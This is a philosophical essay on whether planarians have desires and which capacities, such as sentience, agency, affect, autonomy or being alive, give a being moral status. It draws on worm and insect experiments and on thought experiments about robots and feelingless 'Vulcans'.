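Planarians are hermaphrodites, and many can reproduce sexually, but some species or strains reproduce only by splitting. A worm divides into two or sometimes three pieces, and each piece grows the parts it is missing. According to the 2022 review by Reho and colleagues, planarians split mostly when their numbers are falling and stop when they are crowded.

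Malinowski and colleagues described in 2017 how *D. japonica* tears itself in two. The worm narrows at one point to form a waist, stretches the waist in a series of pulses, and finally tears across it. They argue that mechanics alone can explain where and how it tears. A planarian scrunches when an experimenter cuts it with a blade, but it does much the same damage to itself when it divides.

The head piece keeps the old brain, but the tail piece has to grow a new one. Until it does, it probably cannot steer by light or smell, but it can still move in straight lines and follow whatever it bumps into. Akiyama and colleagues suggest that this may bring it to rest beside a stone or a leaf, out of the sun and the current. If tails do keep some of what a worm has learned, the worm that grows from a tail is affected from the start by experiences its brain never had.

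## Does a planarian want anything?

The loosest theories of desire imply that a planarian wants food, while the strictest imply that it wants nothing. For several theories in between, the answer depends on experiments that nobody has done yet.

Davidson's and Frey's theories are the easiest to apply. A planarian has no language, so on both views it has no desires.

A behavioural desire is only a disposition to bring something about. Planarians with working brains steer towards liver and away from heat, so they have behavioural desires. Scrunching is weaker evidence of such desires, because in the experiments by Reho and colleagues the irritant was dissolved throughout the water and scrunching couldn't get the worms away from it.

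On the functional view, whether planarians have desires depends on what counts as a belief. They do have desires if any internal state that steers the animal counts. If a belief has to be information the worm can use for more than one purpose, the question is open, because nobody has tested planarians for such beliefs. Nobody has tested whether they meet Heyes and Dickinson's criteria for goal-directed action either.

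The sugar experiment weakly suggests that planarians learn from reward. Inoue's worms changed their choice as the light got brighter, so their ranking of options shifts as a drawback grows. On Spurrett's account, preferences should also shift with need, but the researchers did not vary hunger.

| Theory | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Not met | Planarians have no language |
| Frey | Not met | They have no sentences to believe |
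| Functional view | Met if any steering state is a belief; otherwise untested | They steer by smell, but perhaps cannot use the information for anything else |
| Goal-directed action | Untested | Nobody has changed the value of a food and then watched where trained worms go |
| Reward learning | Probably met | Sugar changed which floor they chose, unless a drug blocked dopamine |
| Preference | Met for costs, untested for needs | Brighter light changed their choice; nobody varied their hunger |
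| Behavioural desire | Met | They steer towards food and away from heat |
| Attitudinal desire | Untested | The experiments did not look for a lasting good or bad state |

### Where wanting starts

The behavioural test for desire is too easy to pass. A thermostat would pass it, because it is disposed to bring a room to 20 degrees. The bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar by comparing the current concentration with that of a moment ago, and it changes direction less often while the concentration is rising. A comment on *What it's like to be a worm* cites the biologist Dennis Bray's book *Wetware* for the idea that the bacterium is in effect doing calculus, because it responds to a rate of change. Even a headless planarian contracts in ultraviolet light.

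If moving away from harm is enough for desire, all of these may want something. Otherwise, we face the threshold problem of saying what else desire requires and why adding it turns a mere tendency into a want.

One could accept that thermostats want things, which is odd but consistent. Line 2 of the argument, that planarians want to avoid harm, would then be true, but line 4 would be absurd, because it would give thermostats interests. Feinberg avoided this by requiring some awareness of how things are.

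Rethink Priorities, which has reviewed the evidence on invertebrates, thinks that immediate withdrawal is little evidence that an animal has good or bad experiences, but that long-term protective behaviour might be some evidence. Some biologists have claimed that bacteria fit a well-known list of signs of pain if you delete its references to nerves. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) looked at their evidence for avoidance learning and found only anecdotes from the early 1900s about *Stentor*, a single-celled organism that isn't a bacterium.

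The most likely additional requirements for wanting something are learning from reward, weighing one need against another, having a common scale of value, and having affect. A good requirement would exclude a thermostat but include a hungry baby.

### Learning from reward

A learning requirement rules out thermostats, which do the same thing however often they succeed, but it rules out little else. Birch describes work by Björn Brembs and colleagues on the sea slug *Aplysia*, which bites more often if biting brings a reward. The ganglia that control its mouth can still learn this way after researchers remove them from the slug. So can single neurons from those ganglia, which fire more after a reward signal. Birch concludes that learning this simple is no evidence of sentience. It is also a problem for a theory that desire is nothing more than learning from reward, since such a theory implies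 that a neuron in a dish wants something.

Schroeder can reply that, on his theory, wanting something requires the brain to represent it, and a lone neuron has no representation of food. But then a planarian wants food only if it represents food, and the sugar experiment can't show that it does. The training may only have raised the value the worm attached to smooth floors, without leaving any record of the sugar.

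Samuel's tail pieces apparently moved to the sugar surface without a brain. If that result holds up, either a headless tail wants to be on a smooth floor, or an animal can learn from reward without wanting anything. I think most people would probably say the second, but a defender of the reward theory could accept the first.

### How a roundworm weighs food against a bad smell

Sterelny's cockroach runs from every gust of air, whatever else is going on. An animal that puts up with something bad to get something good seems to be doing more than that. The roundworm *C. elegans* is the best animal in which to see how much more, because researchers have mapped all the connections between its neurons.

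Zalucki, Brown and Key (2023), in *What if worms were sentient?*, assumed for the sake of argument that *C. elegans* has experiences, then looked for the neurons that would have to produce them. Their example was the worm's response to octanol, a smell it avoids. A worm surrounded by food backs away from dilute octanol quickly and briefly, then moves forward again. A hungry worm takes longer to stop, then makes a long reversal, turns and searches elsewhere. It looks as if the hungry worm tolerates the smell for a while in the hope of a meal.

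Five kinds of neuron do most of the work. Biologists give them three-letter names.

1. ASH detects octanol. Worms without ASH ignore dilute octanol, whether or not they are hungry. When researchers switch ASH on artificially, fed and hungry worms back away in the same manner, so ASH alone takes no account of hunger.
2. AWC is active when there is no food, and the smell of food quietens it.
3. AIB receives signals from both ASH and AWC, and combines them.
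4. RIM and AVA, which are connected to AIB and to each other, turn the result into movement. Worms without a working AVA cannot reverse.

Chemicals adjust the circuit. Bacteria, the worm's food, cause other neurons to release serotonin, which makes ASH respond more strongly. Without food, the worm releases octopamine, which cancels that effect.

Zalucki and colleagues point out that the human spinal cord, the retina and the first visual area of the cortex share this layout, in which sensory cells feed layers of connecting cells that drive an output. They argue that none of these produces experience. A patient paralysed in all four limbs could feel the position of his body when researchers stimulated his cortex, and stimulating the optic nerve makes people see flashes of light without input from the retina. They conclude that the worm's circuit probably doesn't produce experience either, and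 that trade-offs are not enough to show that an animal feels anything.

Some details are less settled than their summary implies. They call the circuit necessary and sufficient for the trade-off, but worms without RIM can still make long reversals, and nobody had tested the response to octanol after altering RIM or AVA alone. The results for AIB are also puzzling, because destroying it made hungry worms behave like fed ones, while reducing its activity made fed worms behave like hungry ones.

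Another objection to the spinal cord comparison is that a spinal cord is one part of an animal whose brain does the feeling, whereas the worm's circuit belongs to the only brain the worm has. A layout that produces no experience as a small part of a human nervous system might still produce it as a large part of a worm's. This only leaves the possibility open, though, and Zalucki and colleagues are right that such a simple trade-off is poor evidence of experience.

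### Trade-offs that involve more than immediate signals

*When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025) largely agrees about *C. elegans* but defends trade-offs as evidence of sentience in other animals. In the experiments it discusses, a harmful barrier of copper or fructose separates the worm from diacetyl, a chemical whose smell usually means food. The worm is more likely to cross if the smell is stronger, the barrier is weaker or it hasn't eaten for a few hours. Its neurons in effect add up the signals for going forward and for turning back. Nothing suggests that the worm represents the food itself rather than just reacting to the smell.

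Hermit crabs seem to do more. A crab that gets a small electric shock inside its shell may leave, but it takes a higher voltage to drive it out of a better shell, or out of any shell when it smells a predator. Crabs judge shells by size, weight, fit and colour, using sight, touch and memory. In one experiment, bumblebees chose between a cool feeder with weak sugar water and a hot one with stronger sugar water, and they accepted the heat when the difference in sugar was large enough. They had to choose where to land before they could feel the heat or taste the sugar, so they must have relied on what they had learned. Bees chose the same way when the feeders were empty, though that follow-up used only ten bees.

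Brown and Birch list seven ways an animal might produce a trade-off, four that involve sentience and three that don't. For example, an animal might feel the heat and the sweetness together and act on the stronger feeling. Or one unconscious state might suppress another, as hunger suppresses threat detection in *C. elegans*. Or the animal might follow a fixed, evolved rule. Some parasitic wasps seem to decide when to stop laying eggs in a patch by a rule based on how many hosts they have met there, without needing to feel that the patch is good or bad.

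The planarian's choice between liver and light is more like the roundworm's trade-off than the bee's. The planarian senses both the smell and the light while it is choosing, so it does not need to remember or expect anything. The sugar-trained planarians did rely on past experience, but they had nothing to lose by going to the smooth side.

### Whether the objection reaches desire

Zalucki and colleagues ask what is left for experience to explain once we know the circuit behind a behaviour. They mention a group of neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that are necessary and sufficient to make a hungry mouse look for food and eat it. This may be a reason to doubt that the feeling of hunger causes the search, but not that the mouse wants food. On the functional view, those neurons are part of the mouse's desire for food, so finding them helps explain how that desire works.

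So the objection doesn't affect behavioural desire, but it does threaten the claim that the roundworm weighs its options, at least where hunger is concerned. Suppose two people cross hot sand to reach the sea. One feels the heat and decides that the swim is worth it, while the other has numb feet. Only the first has weighed anything. According to Birch, hunger makes *C. elegans* less sensitive to the threat through what is probably a single inhibitory connection, which makes the worm more like the person with numb feet. The worm comes closer to weighing when it adds up smell and barrier, because both signals count towards the result.

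Researchers could find out which of the two people a planarian resembles. At 800 lux, Inoue's worms split between food and darkness. If worms that hadn't eaten for two weeks chose the food more often than recently fed ones, their choice would depend on hunger as well as on the brightness of the light. The researchers would then expose both groups to the same light with no food present. If the hungry worms avoided it as strongly as the others did, hunger must have made food more attractive, not just made the worms less averse to light. That would be good evidence of a preference in Spurrett's sense.

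### A common scale of value

In the 1980s and 1990s, Michel Cabanac and his colleagues argued that animals compare different needs by how good or bad they feel. Brown and Birch describe an experiment in which thirsty rats went through a tunnel to reach a drink. The researchers varied the temperature of the tunnel and the sweetness of the drink. The rats drank a little more with each increase in either, and the pattern was smooth enough for the researchers to predict how much the rats would drink at an untested combination. Cabanac thought the rats compared warmth and sweetness by how much pleasure each gave them.

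Simon Brown doubts that even humans have such a currency. Pain tends to seize our attention, so it may stop us from considering our other needs instead of helping us weigh them. If he is right, desire can't require a common currency, because people plainly want things.

It would still be interesting to find a common scale in a planarian, and there is a simple test for one. Suppose a certain light balances a certain amount of liver, so that half the worms go each way, and a certain temperature balances the same amount of liver. If the worm weighs everything on one scale, that light and that temperature should also balance each other. Inoue's ranking of the four stimuli doesn't settle this, because it compares only particular strengths of each. Even a perfect balance might show only that the signals affect the worm's steering equally. To show a scale of *value*, we would want to find the same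 trade-offs in some other behaviour, such as how long the worm keeps searching.

### What evidence of affect looks like

Requiring affect would solve the threshold problem, since nobody thinks a thermostat feels good or bad. But affect is hard to detect in an animal that can't report anything.

The fruit flies that Mogensen discusses show what to look for in a planarian. Their agitation grew with the number of shadows, came with a change in how they fed, and continued after the shadows had gone, whereas a reflex normally ends soon after its cause. No single feature is decisive, since scrunching also increases with the dose of an irritant and a burglar alarm keeps ringing after the burglar has left. But a state that lasts, grows with the threat and changes how the animal treats food plays much of the role that fear plays in us.

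Birch describes another kind of evidence. Researchers teach an animal that green means a reward and blue means a punishment, then show it a colour in between. Stressed animals are less willing to take a chance on the ambiguous colour, and animals that have just had an unexpected treat are more willing. Researchers have repeatedly found such biases in bees and fruit flies, using various stimuli. The biases suggest that a good or bad state can affect how an animal judges something unrelated to its cause, as a person's mood does, but they don't show that the insect feels the state.

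Even *C. elegans* shows a hint of this. After an electric shock it speeds up and ignores food for a while, and the researchers who found this compared it to fear. We have less evidence for planarians. Reho and colleagues filmed their worms while the worms were still in the irritant, so the films can't show whether any bad state outlasts its cause. To test this, one could expose planarians to one, three or ten flashes of ultraviolet light, wait for them to start gliding again, and then offer them liver. If worms exposed to more flashes took longer to start eating, although they moved at normal speed, that would resemble the fly result. Until someone tries this, we have no good evidence that planarians have attitudinal desires or aversions.

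### Markers of consciousness

If affect has to be conscious, evidence that planarians are conscious would help too. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka look for evidence of consciousness in learning. In a 2007 passage that Zalucki and colleagues quote, Ginsburg and Jablonka count an animal as conscious in at least a very basic way when overall sensations guide its actions so that it can learn flexibly by association. Zalucki and colleagues reply that *C. elegans* would qualify.

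Ginsburg and Jablonka's later marker, unlimited associative learning, is more demanding. An animal that has it can learn about new stimuli, combinations of features from several senses, and events separated by a gap in time. People can learn to blink at the right moment when a tone is followed a second later by a puff of air in the eye, and there is some evidence that they have to be aware of the tone to learn this. Fruit flies can learn across a similar gap with visual cues, but distracting them during the gap disrupts their learning, which suggests that it depends on attention.

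By this standard, flatworms have at most limited learning. Kelso and colleagues could not get planarians to associate a light with a shock even when the two overlapped, and in the sugar experiments the floor texture was present throughout. This doesn't show that planarians are unconscious, because an animal might feel pain without being able to learn much from it.

Birch sorts animals by the strength of the evidence for sentience rather than by a single test. An animal is a "sentience candidate" if there is a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and enough evidence to work out sensible precautions. He puts octopuses and their relatives, crabs, lobsters and adult insects in this group. An animal is an "investigation priority" if the evidence is still too thin but more research is urgent. This group includes spiders, snails, insect larvae and nematodes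 such as *C. elegans*, but flatworms are in neither group.

It would be consistent to treat planarians like nematodes. They have far more neurons, though Birch considers that very weak evidence, and they respond to irritants, combine information from different senses and scrunch less after painkillers. How strong this evidence is depends on how strictly one scores it. Zalucki and colleagues credit the nematode *C. elegans* with five of the eight criteria for pain that Birch and his colleagues proposed, while Birch doubts that it meets more than one. Faunalytics' *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?* summarises an argument that this method will eventually include every animal, because researchers keep finding new markers and no marker counts against sentience. This is a fair objection to adding up markers, but it is weaker if researchers give less weight to a marker when they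 discover how simple its mechanism is, as Brown and Birch do with the nematode's trade-offs.

### When one worm becomes two

A planarian may tear itself in two, and a couple of weeks later there may be two complete worms. They can't both be the original, because they are two animals and it was one. This complicates the seemingly natural assumption that if a planarian wants things, one subject has those wants and will still have interests tomorrow.

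When a planarian is cut in two, the worm that grows from the head has the better claim to be the original, since it keeps the brain that controlled the original's movements. But experiments on regrown worms suggest that even if the head dies, the worm that grows from the tail may retain some of what the original learned. Derek Parfit imagined a human version, in which surgeons put each half of a man's brain into a different body. He concluded that the man's ties of memory and character to the two survivors matter more than whether either of them is him.

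Fission counts against lasting interests in planarians much more than against momentary ones. A worm in an irritant, if it can suffer, has an interest in relief now, regardless of which later worm it will be. An interest in the future would depend on ties to that future, and a remembered preference for smooth floors is a very weak tie.

An undivided planarian seems to be a single subject. It apparently needs its brain to steer towards food, so the brain is the only good candidate for the thing that does the wanting. A severed tail would then want nothing until it had grown a new brain. An attached tail might still flinch without the brain being involved. Birch suggests something similar about insects that reportedly carry on as normal after terrible injuries, such as a locust that kept eating while a mantis ate it. Local ganglia, he thinks, might handle injuries to their own part of the body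 while the brain goes on evaluating risks and rewards.

### A devaluation experiment for planarians

Adams and Dickinson's experiment with rats could be adapted to find out whether planarians act on what they expect. It might go like this:

1. Put hungry worms one at a time in a T-shaped maze with identical arms. For half the worms, a left turn leads to liver and a right turn to egg yolk, and for the rest it is the other way round. Add the food only after the worm has reached the end of an arm, so that it can't find its way by smell. Block one arm on some trials so that every worm visits both equally often. Change the floor between trials to remove mucus trails, and rotate the maze so that the worms can't steer by anything outside it.
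2. In a separate dish, let each worm eat one of the foods and then move it to a weak irritant. On other days, let it eat the other food and move it to clean water. Spoil liver for half the worms and egg for the rest.
3. Offer both foods in a fresh dish, to check that the worms now eat less of the spoiled one.
4. Return the worms to a clean maze with no food, and have a camera record each worm's first turn.
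5. Put both foods back in the maze and continue for several days.

Each worm is its own control, because any general effect of the irritant would make both arms equally unattractive. A worm that doesn't connect the turns with the foods should choose the arm of the unspoiled food half the time. If worms actually chose it 65 per cent of the time, researchers would need about 85 of them for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference from chance at the usual significance level. Most of the planarian experiments described so far used fewer than 25 worms in each group.

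If the worms still ate both foods equally in step 3, the irritant would not have spoiled either food for them, and the researchers could learn nothing about desire from the rest of the experiment. They would need another way to make the worms like a food less.

If the worms instead disliked the spoiled food but chose both arms equally often in step 4, step 5 would show why. If they began to avoid the arm with the spoiled food only after tasting it there again, they would be simple reward learners, which can count as wanting the food on Dretske's theory but not by Heyes and Dickinson's criteria. If they never came to avoid that arm, they had probably not learned which turn led to which food, and the result would be as uninformative as a failure in step 3.

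The most interesting result would be if worms turned away from the spoiled food on their first choice in step 4. They would have had to remember what each turn led to and combine this with a dislike they had acquired somewhere else. That would meet the desire criterion and nearly meet the belief criterion, which could be tested further by swapping the foods between the arms. It would also be the first good evidence that a planarian has the brute expectation Feinberg thought desire requires. It would not show that the worm felt anything, since a computer program could pass the same test.

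## Which capacity makes a being matter morally?

A planarian that passed the devaluation test would want liver in a fairly strong sense. Whether anyone should care if it gets liver still depends on which capacities give a being moral status. Philosophers have proposed many, from being alive to being able to reason about justice.

A capacity can be enough for moral status without being necessary, so someone can accept several of these proposals at once. The proposals conflict over beings that have one capacity and lack the others. Such beings are hard to find, which is why much of the debate is about robots, aliens and imaginary sea creatures.

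### From having desires to having a welfare

Line 4 of the argument, that desire is what gives a being interests, is close to the desire-fulfilment theory of welfare. On this theory, very roughly, a being's life goes well to the extent that the being gets what it wants. This explains how a woman can be worse off because her husband is deceiving her, even if she never finds out, since she wants a faithful husband and doesn't have one.

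Hardly anyone accepts the theory in this simple form. In an example from Derek Parfit, a train passenger meets a sick stranger and comes to want him to recover. He does, but she never sees him again or learns of his recovery. She got what she wanted, but it is hard to believe that her life went better for it. Some philosophers therefore count only desires about one's own life. Others count only what we want for its own sake, or only what we would want if we were better informed.

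The step from desires to welfare goes like this:

1. It is good for a being to get what it wants.
2. If something can be good for a being, then its life can go better or worse.
3. A being can want things without being conscious.
4. So the life of a being that isn't conscious can go better or worse.

Another principle is that any being whose life can go better or worse has moral status. Lee (2022), in *Speciesism and Sentientism*, describes this principle as nearly universally accepted. Together with line 4 above, it implies that some possible beings matter morally even though they have no experiences. The philosophers Shelly Kagan and Gwen Bradford accept this conclusion.

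One could instead reject line 2. Perhaps getting what it wants improves a being's life only if that life can already go better or worse, which depends on something else, such as sentience. Similarly, scoring a goal improves a team's position in a match only if the team is playing in that match.

### Why Samsung is a problem

Companies seem to fit the argument too, because on the functional view they may have desires of their own. If so, breaking up a company could wrong the company itself, not only its workers and shareholders. Most people find this incredible, and Mogensen writes that "we do not feel sympathy for Samsung."

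Mogensen replies that companies have the wrong kind of desire. He thinks only attitudinal desires, which involve a positive emotional response to the thing wanted, contribute to welfare. A company may pursue market share for decades without ever looking forward to having it. Sumner and Heathwood had already restricted the theory in this way to deal with cases like the last slice of pizza, so the restriction was not made just to exclude companies.

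How well the reply works depends on what an emotion is. Suppose a company nearly goes bankrupt, and for years afterwards every division is more cautious, even about matters unrelated to the crisis. If a lasting state that changes many decisions is enough for fear, the company is afraid. Many theories of emotion avoid this result because they require a being to register changes in its own body, such as a racing heart. Mogensen worries that these theories may describe only how emotions arise in animals, and would wrongly rule out emotions in other beings.

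### A robot who pleads for her child

Kagan imagines that we discover a planet of robots who make art, have friends and raise families. According to our best science, they are not conscious. A scientist captures a small robot and, despite its protests, is about to cut it open when its mother runs up and begs him to stop. Kagan thinks it would obviously be wrong to go on. He concludes that agency is enough for moral status, and by agency he means having preferences about oneself that guide one's behaviour.

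The example keeps goals, intelligence and emotional behaviour but removes consciousness, so it doesn't show which of the remaining features matters. Mogensen shares Kagan's reaction but thinks emotion explains it, since companies also have agency in Kagan's sense and nobody much minds dismantling them. To test this, suppose the mother instead says calmly that she would prefer the child not be taken apart, and goes back to work when the scientist refuses. I suspect the case for sparing the child would then seem weaker to many people.

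The original reaction may be unreliable, though. Picturing a mother pleading for her child without picturing her as feeling something is very hard, whatever the story says. Mogensen admits this and gives the case only a little weight. The scientist is also relying on a theory of consciousness that could be mistaken, so cutting the child open would be reckless even if only conscious beings matter.

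In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher of mind David Chalmers says his intuitions waver about "zombies", beings as much like us as possible but without consciousness. If a runaway trolley must hit either one conscious human or five zombies, he thinks one should save the human. If the choice is between one conscious chicken and a whole planet of zombies, he is unsure what is right. In practice he would save the planet, because even a small chance that so many zombies matter would be reason enough.

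### The case for requiring feeling

Peter Singer argued that a being that cannot suffer or enjoy things has no interests. A mouse has an interest in not being kicked along the road because it would suffer, but a stone has no such interest. This view is appealing because it ties moral status to whether things matter to the being itself.

Smithies, in *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, develops that idea with a creature he calls the Blob. It drifts on the sea floor and has sensations, perceptions and thoughts, but no feelings for or against anything. It may see something red and think "That is red", but it doesn't care whether red things are there or whether it goes on existing. Smithies thinks we could destroy the Blob but not harm it. He explains this with a principle from the philosopher Peter Railton, that what is good for someone must be able to appeal to her. Smithies infers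 that only a being that wants something for its own sake can have a welfare.

Smithies then argues that wanting requires feeling, using Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off. The man doesn't want music or news, and he gets no pleasure from doing it. On the functional view, he wants radios to be on. Smithies replies that a desire always gives someone some reason to act, and this man has no reason to turn on radios. According to Smithies, the man lacks any tendency to feel attracted to doing so. If that is right, a being that cannot feel has no real desires, and nothing is good or bad for it.

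But something other than feeling might also make the man's behaviour sensible. Quinn thought the man lacked a belief that turning on radios would do any good. If he believed that a playing radio kept lonely neighbours company, turning it on would make sense even if he felt nothing about it. Smithies answers that such a belief only passes on the reasons that support it, so it cannot be their source. Chalmers points out that one could say the same of beliefs about mathematics, and nobody concludes that mathematics depends on feelings. I think this is the weakest part of Smithies's argument, although his verdict on the Blob is plausible without it.

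Kagan objects that Singer accuses people of prejudice for discounting the interests of other species, yet ignores the interests of beings that cannot feel. Lee thinks the two positions differ, because some animals clearly have interests, but it is not clear that any being without consciousness does. People who favour humans over dogs give less weight to interests that dogs plainly have, whereas those who think only conscious beings matter morally can deny that the robot child has any interests to weigh.

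### Thinkers who feel neither pleasure nor pain

Chalmers accepts, with some hesitation, that moral status requires consciousness, but he is sure that it doesn't require pleasure or pain. He imagines "philosophical Vulcans", a more extreme version of the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*. They perceive, think and act consciously, and may devote their lives to science or to helping others, but they never feel happy, sad, pleased or hurt. Chalmers thinks that killing one to save an hour's drive would be monstrous, and about as bad as killing a human.

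Chalmers supports this with an argument about people whose emotions are very faint. If a being with no feelings had no moral status, then either a tiny difference in feeling would make an enormous moral difference, or people who feel less would matter less than the rest of us. He finds the second option monstrous too. A defender of sentience could accept the first and say that status depends on having the capacity at all, not on how much one feels. Any view with a cut-off, including the view that consciousness is what counts, separates beings that differ only slightly.

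Smithies explains our reaction differently. It would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest to save an hour, even though a rainforest has no welfare. The rainforest matters because of its value to others, and perhaps the same is true of Vulcans. Chalmers replies that killing a Vulcan would be just as bad even if it made no difference to anyone else. I find this fairly convincing, though anyone who imagines the case is still a feeling person who may value Vulcans.

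We can also easily put feelings back into the story without noticing, for example by picturing a Vulcan scientist as disappointed when her experiment fails. Smithies warns that removing bodily pleasures and pains isn't enough, and recalls Fred Feldman's example of an injured motorcyclist who has had so much anaesthetic that he has no sensations. The motorcyclist can still be pleased that he survived, which a Vulcan couldn't be.

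Even if Vulcans matter, consciousness may not be the reason, because they also have goals and can reason. Isolating consciousness requires a far simpler being. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, describes an animal fixed to the sea floor whose whole mental life is one low, muffled tone that never changes. He doubts that it matters much more than an unconscious organism growing beside it. Chalmers is also unsure about creatures like this. He is tempted to say that any consciousness gives a being some moral status and that conscious thought gives it full status, but he calls neither claim obvious.

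### Beings that feel but want nothing

Jeff McMahan describes beings that feel but have no memory or desires, the reverse of the Vulcan case. If one of them were in pain for a minute, it would not remember the minute before, expect the minute after, or want the pain to stop. If only desires gave a being interests, the pain would not be bad for it, which is hard to accept. The case therefore supports sentience over desire as the capacity that makes a being matter morally.

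A being with no memories, expectations or wants is little more than its experiences, so we might also doubt that the being itself matters. One might think that its pain is bad and that we should stop it, but that there is hardly anyone for whose sake we would be stopping it. Replacing it with another such being that had equally pleasant experiences would seem to involve no loss, and few of us think that about a person or a dog.

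These intuitions may also mislead, because such beings may not be possible. Many philosophers think that pain is unpleasant partly because the being that feels it wants it to stop. If they are right, a being with no desires could have the sensation without minding it, and anyone who feels sorry for such a being is probably imagining that it wants relief.

### Agents without feelings

Delon, Cook and colleagues (2020), in *Consider the agent in the arthropod*, agree with Kagan that agency is enough for a being to matter morally, and apply this to insects and their relatives. An air bubble rises because forces push it up, but a honeybee can choose between ways of reaching a goal and learn from the results. They argue that an animal that represents its goals and pursues them flexibly has interests that we can frustrate, whether or not it feels anything. This view is easier to apply in practice,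 because researchers can test whether an ant avoids what harmed it before, but may never find out whether it suffers.

Delon and colleagues cite blindsight as evidence that this does not require sentience. People with damage to the part of the brain that handles vision may report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet detect where an object is or how it is moving. Blindsight shows that a conscious person can do a good deal unconsciously, but not that anything is good or bad for a being that does everything unconsciously. Companies also choose between ways of reaching their goals and learn from the results, so the Samsung problem applies here too. Delon and colleagues could avoid it by relying on another of their suggestions, that insects may represent situations as good or bad for their own bodies. That would bring their view closer to Mogensen's.

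In *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status*, Wilcox (2020) argues that we don't have to choose between agency and sentience, because every sentient being is an agent and every agent is sentient. He starts from the theory that pleasure comes from satisfying a desire for something for its own sake. Someone who loves cherries enjoys the taste of a ripe one, but a grower who wants to taste it only to check the crop gets no pleasure from satisfying that desire. On this theory, a being that can feel pleasure must have desires. It can then act for a reason by combining those desires with something like beliefs, such as a mental map of where food is.

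In the other direction, Wilcox argues that every agent can feel. He reasons that an agent must want at least one thing for its own sake, because otherwise it would have no motive to do anything, and that satisfying this desire will give it pleasure. The last step looks doubtful. Even if pleasure requires a satisfied desire, a desire may be satisfied without pleasure, just as oxygen can be present without fire. If unfeeling agents are possible, Wilcox has to decide whether they matter morally, which is the question Kagan raises with his robots.

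### Respect for those who govern themselves

Mogensen agrees that killing Vulcans is wrong, but for a different reason. He thinks that nothing can benefit or harm them, because welfare requires affect, but that we can still wrong them by overriding their decisions. He draws on Quinn's distinction between obligations of humanity, which concern others' welfare, and obligations of respect, which come from rational agents' authority to run their own lives.

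We have obligations to respect one another. For example, it is wrong to slip meat into a vegan housemate's stew, even if the protein would do her good and she avoids meat for the animals' sake rather than her own. Mogensen sees no reason why such obligations should disappear when someone has no welfare. Respect also helps explain why killing a depressed person against her wishes seems about as wrong as killing a happy one, even though the happy person would usually lose more.

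Mogensen describes an autonomous being as one that can reflect on what to do, judge reasonably well what is worth doing, and act accordingly, and whose values nobody has implanted by manipulation. Babies and dogs lack these abilities, but Mogensen thinks welfare is also a basis for moral status, so they can matter morally without being autonomous.

Whether an unconscious being could be autonomous is less clear. Autonomy requires rational beliefs, and these may depend on experience. Someone with blindsight who correctly guesses that there is an object to her left does not seem justified in believing it, because she has no experience of seeing it. If all knowledge of the world depends on experience, Kagan's robots cannot be autonomous, however cleverly they behave. If it doesn't, Mogensen thinks that insisting autonomy matters only in conscious beings resembles a prejudice against unconscious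 beings.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an artificial system with no experiences could in principle be a person. They start from John Rawls's account of who counts as a free and equal citizen, which requires two "moral powers": the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and be moved by them, and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes life worthwhile. They argue that neither power requires sentience. They don't think current systems have these powers, or that future ones will develop them unless someone designs them to.

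One might object that Rawls had no reason to mention feeling, because every citizen he had in mind could feel. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that adding sentience now would base citizenship on a controversial theory of the mind, and Rawls wanted citizenship to rest on ideas that people with very different philosophies could share. That is a good reason for a state not to make rights depend on a theory of consciousness, but a weaker reason for an individual to believe that an unfeeling system can be wronged, since individuals may rely on controversial views when deciding what to believe.

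### Being alive

Some environmental philosophers think any living thing has moral status. Kenneth Goodpaster argued in *On Being Morally Considerable* (1978) that sentience is only one way some organisms meet their needs, so it would be odd if sentience were the reason those needs mattered. A tree needs water whether or not it can feel thirst. Paul Taylor, in *Respect for Nature* (1986), described every organism as pursuing its own good in its own way, even if it isn't aware of anything.

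Gary Varner, in *In Nature's Interests?* (1998), argues that some interests come from biology rather than desire. His example is sailors who needed vitamin C to avoid scurvy before anyone had heard of vitamins. They had an interest in getting it, though they could not have wanted it as vitamin C. The example isn't decisive, because the sailors wanted to stay well, and vitamin C was a means to that.

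These philosophers also have to explain why a plant's need for water differs from an engine's need for oil. Varner answers that an organ's function depends on what it did for the organism's ancestors, and engines have no ancestors. That separates plants from engines, but it isn't obvious why descent should determine whether we can wrong something or only damage it. Most people also kill bacteria every time they brush their teeth and feel no regret. A defender can say that bacteria matter very slightly, and Varner holds that it is worse for a being with desires to die than for one without them. But then a bacterium's moral status will hardly ever affect what we should do.

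### Regan's combination

Regan combined several of these capacities. In *The Case for Animal Rights* he calls a being the "subject-of-a-life" if it has beliefs and desires, perception and memory, a sense of its own future, feelings of pleasure and pain, the ability to act in pursuit of its goals, an identity that lasts over time, and a welfare of its own. He thought normal mammals at least a year old clearly qualify, and that all who qualify have equal value.

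Regan's list describes well the beings whose moral status is least in doubt. But because it includes so many capacities, we can't use it to work out which of them make a being matter morally, and the hard cases are beings with only some of them. A newborn baby or a fish, for example, may have no sense of its future and still be able to suffer. Regan offered the list as sufficient for mattering morally and left open whether it is necessary.

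### The criteria applied to four cases

The table applies each criterion to a suicidal adult, a planarian, a patient who does almost nothing unless prompted, and Kagan's robot mother. A question mark means the answer depends on something unsettled.

| What gives moral status | Suicidal person | Planarian | Patient without spontaneous motivation | Unconscious robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | Yes | ? Nobody knows whether it feels | Yes, if the patient can still feel pain, as seems likely | No |
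| Any consciousness | Yes | ? Nobody knows whether it is conscious | Yes | No |
| Agency or behavioural desire | Yes | Yes on the loosest account; ? on stricter ones | Yes, at least when prompted | Yes |
| Desire backed by affect | Yes | ? Nobody has looked for lasting emotional states | ? The emotions may be dull or only cut off from action | ? Depends on whether emotion can be unconscious |
| Autonomy | Yes, though a crisis may impair it | No | ? Can reason, but may rarely reflect unprompted | ? Depends on whether rational belief needs experience |
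| The two moral powers | Yes | No | ? Can understand fairness, but may not pursue any view of a good life | Yes, if the powers don't need sentience |
| Biological interests | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, because it isn't alive |
| Subject-of-a-life | Yes | Almost certainly not | Probably | No, because it has no feelings |

A suicidal person has moral status on every one of these views. Respect for their autonomy doesn't imply that others should stand aside, because a suicidal crisis usually passes and can weaken the ability to govern oneself that such respect protects.

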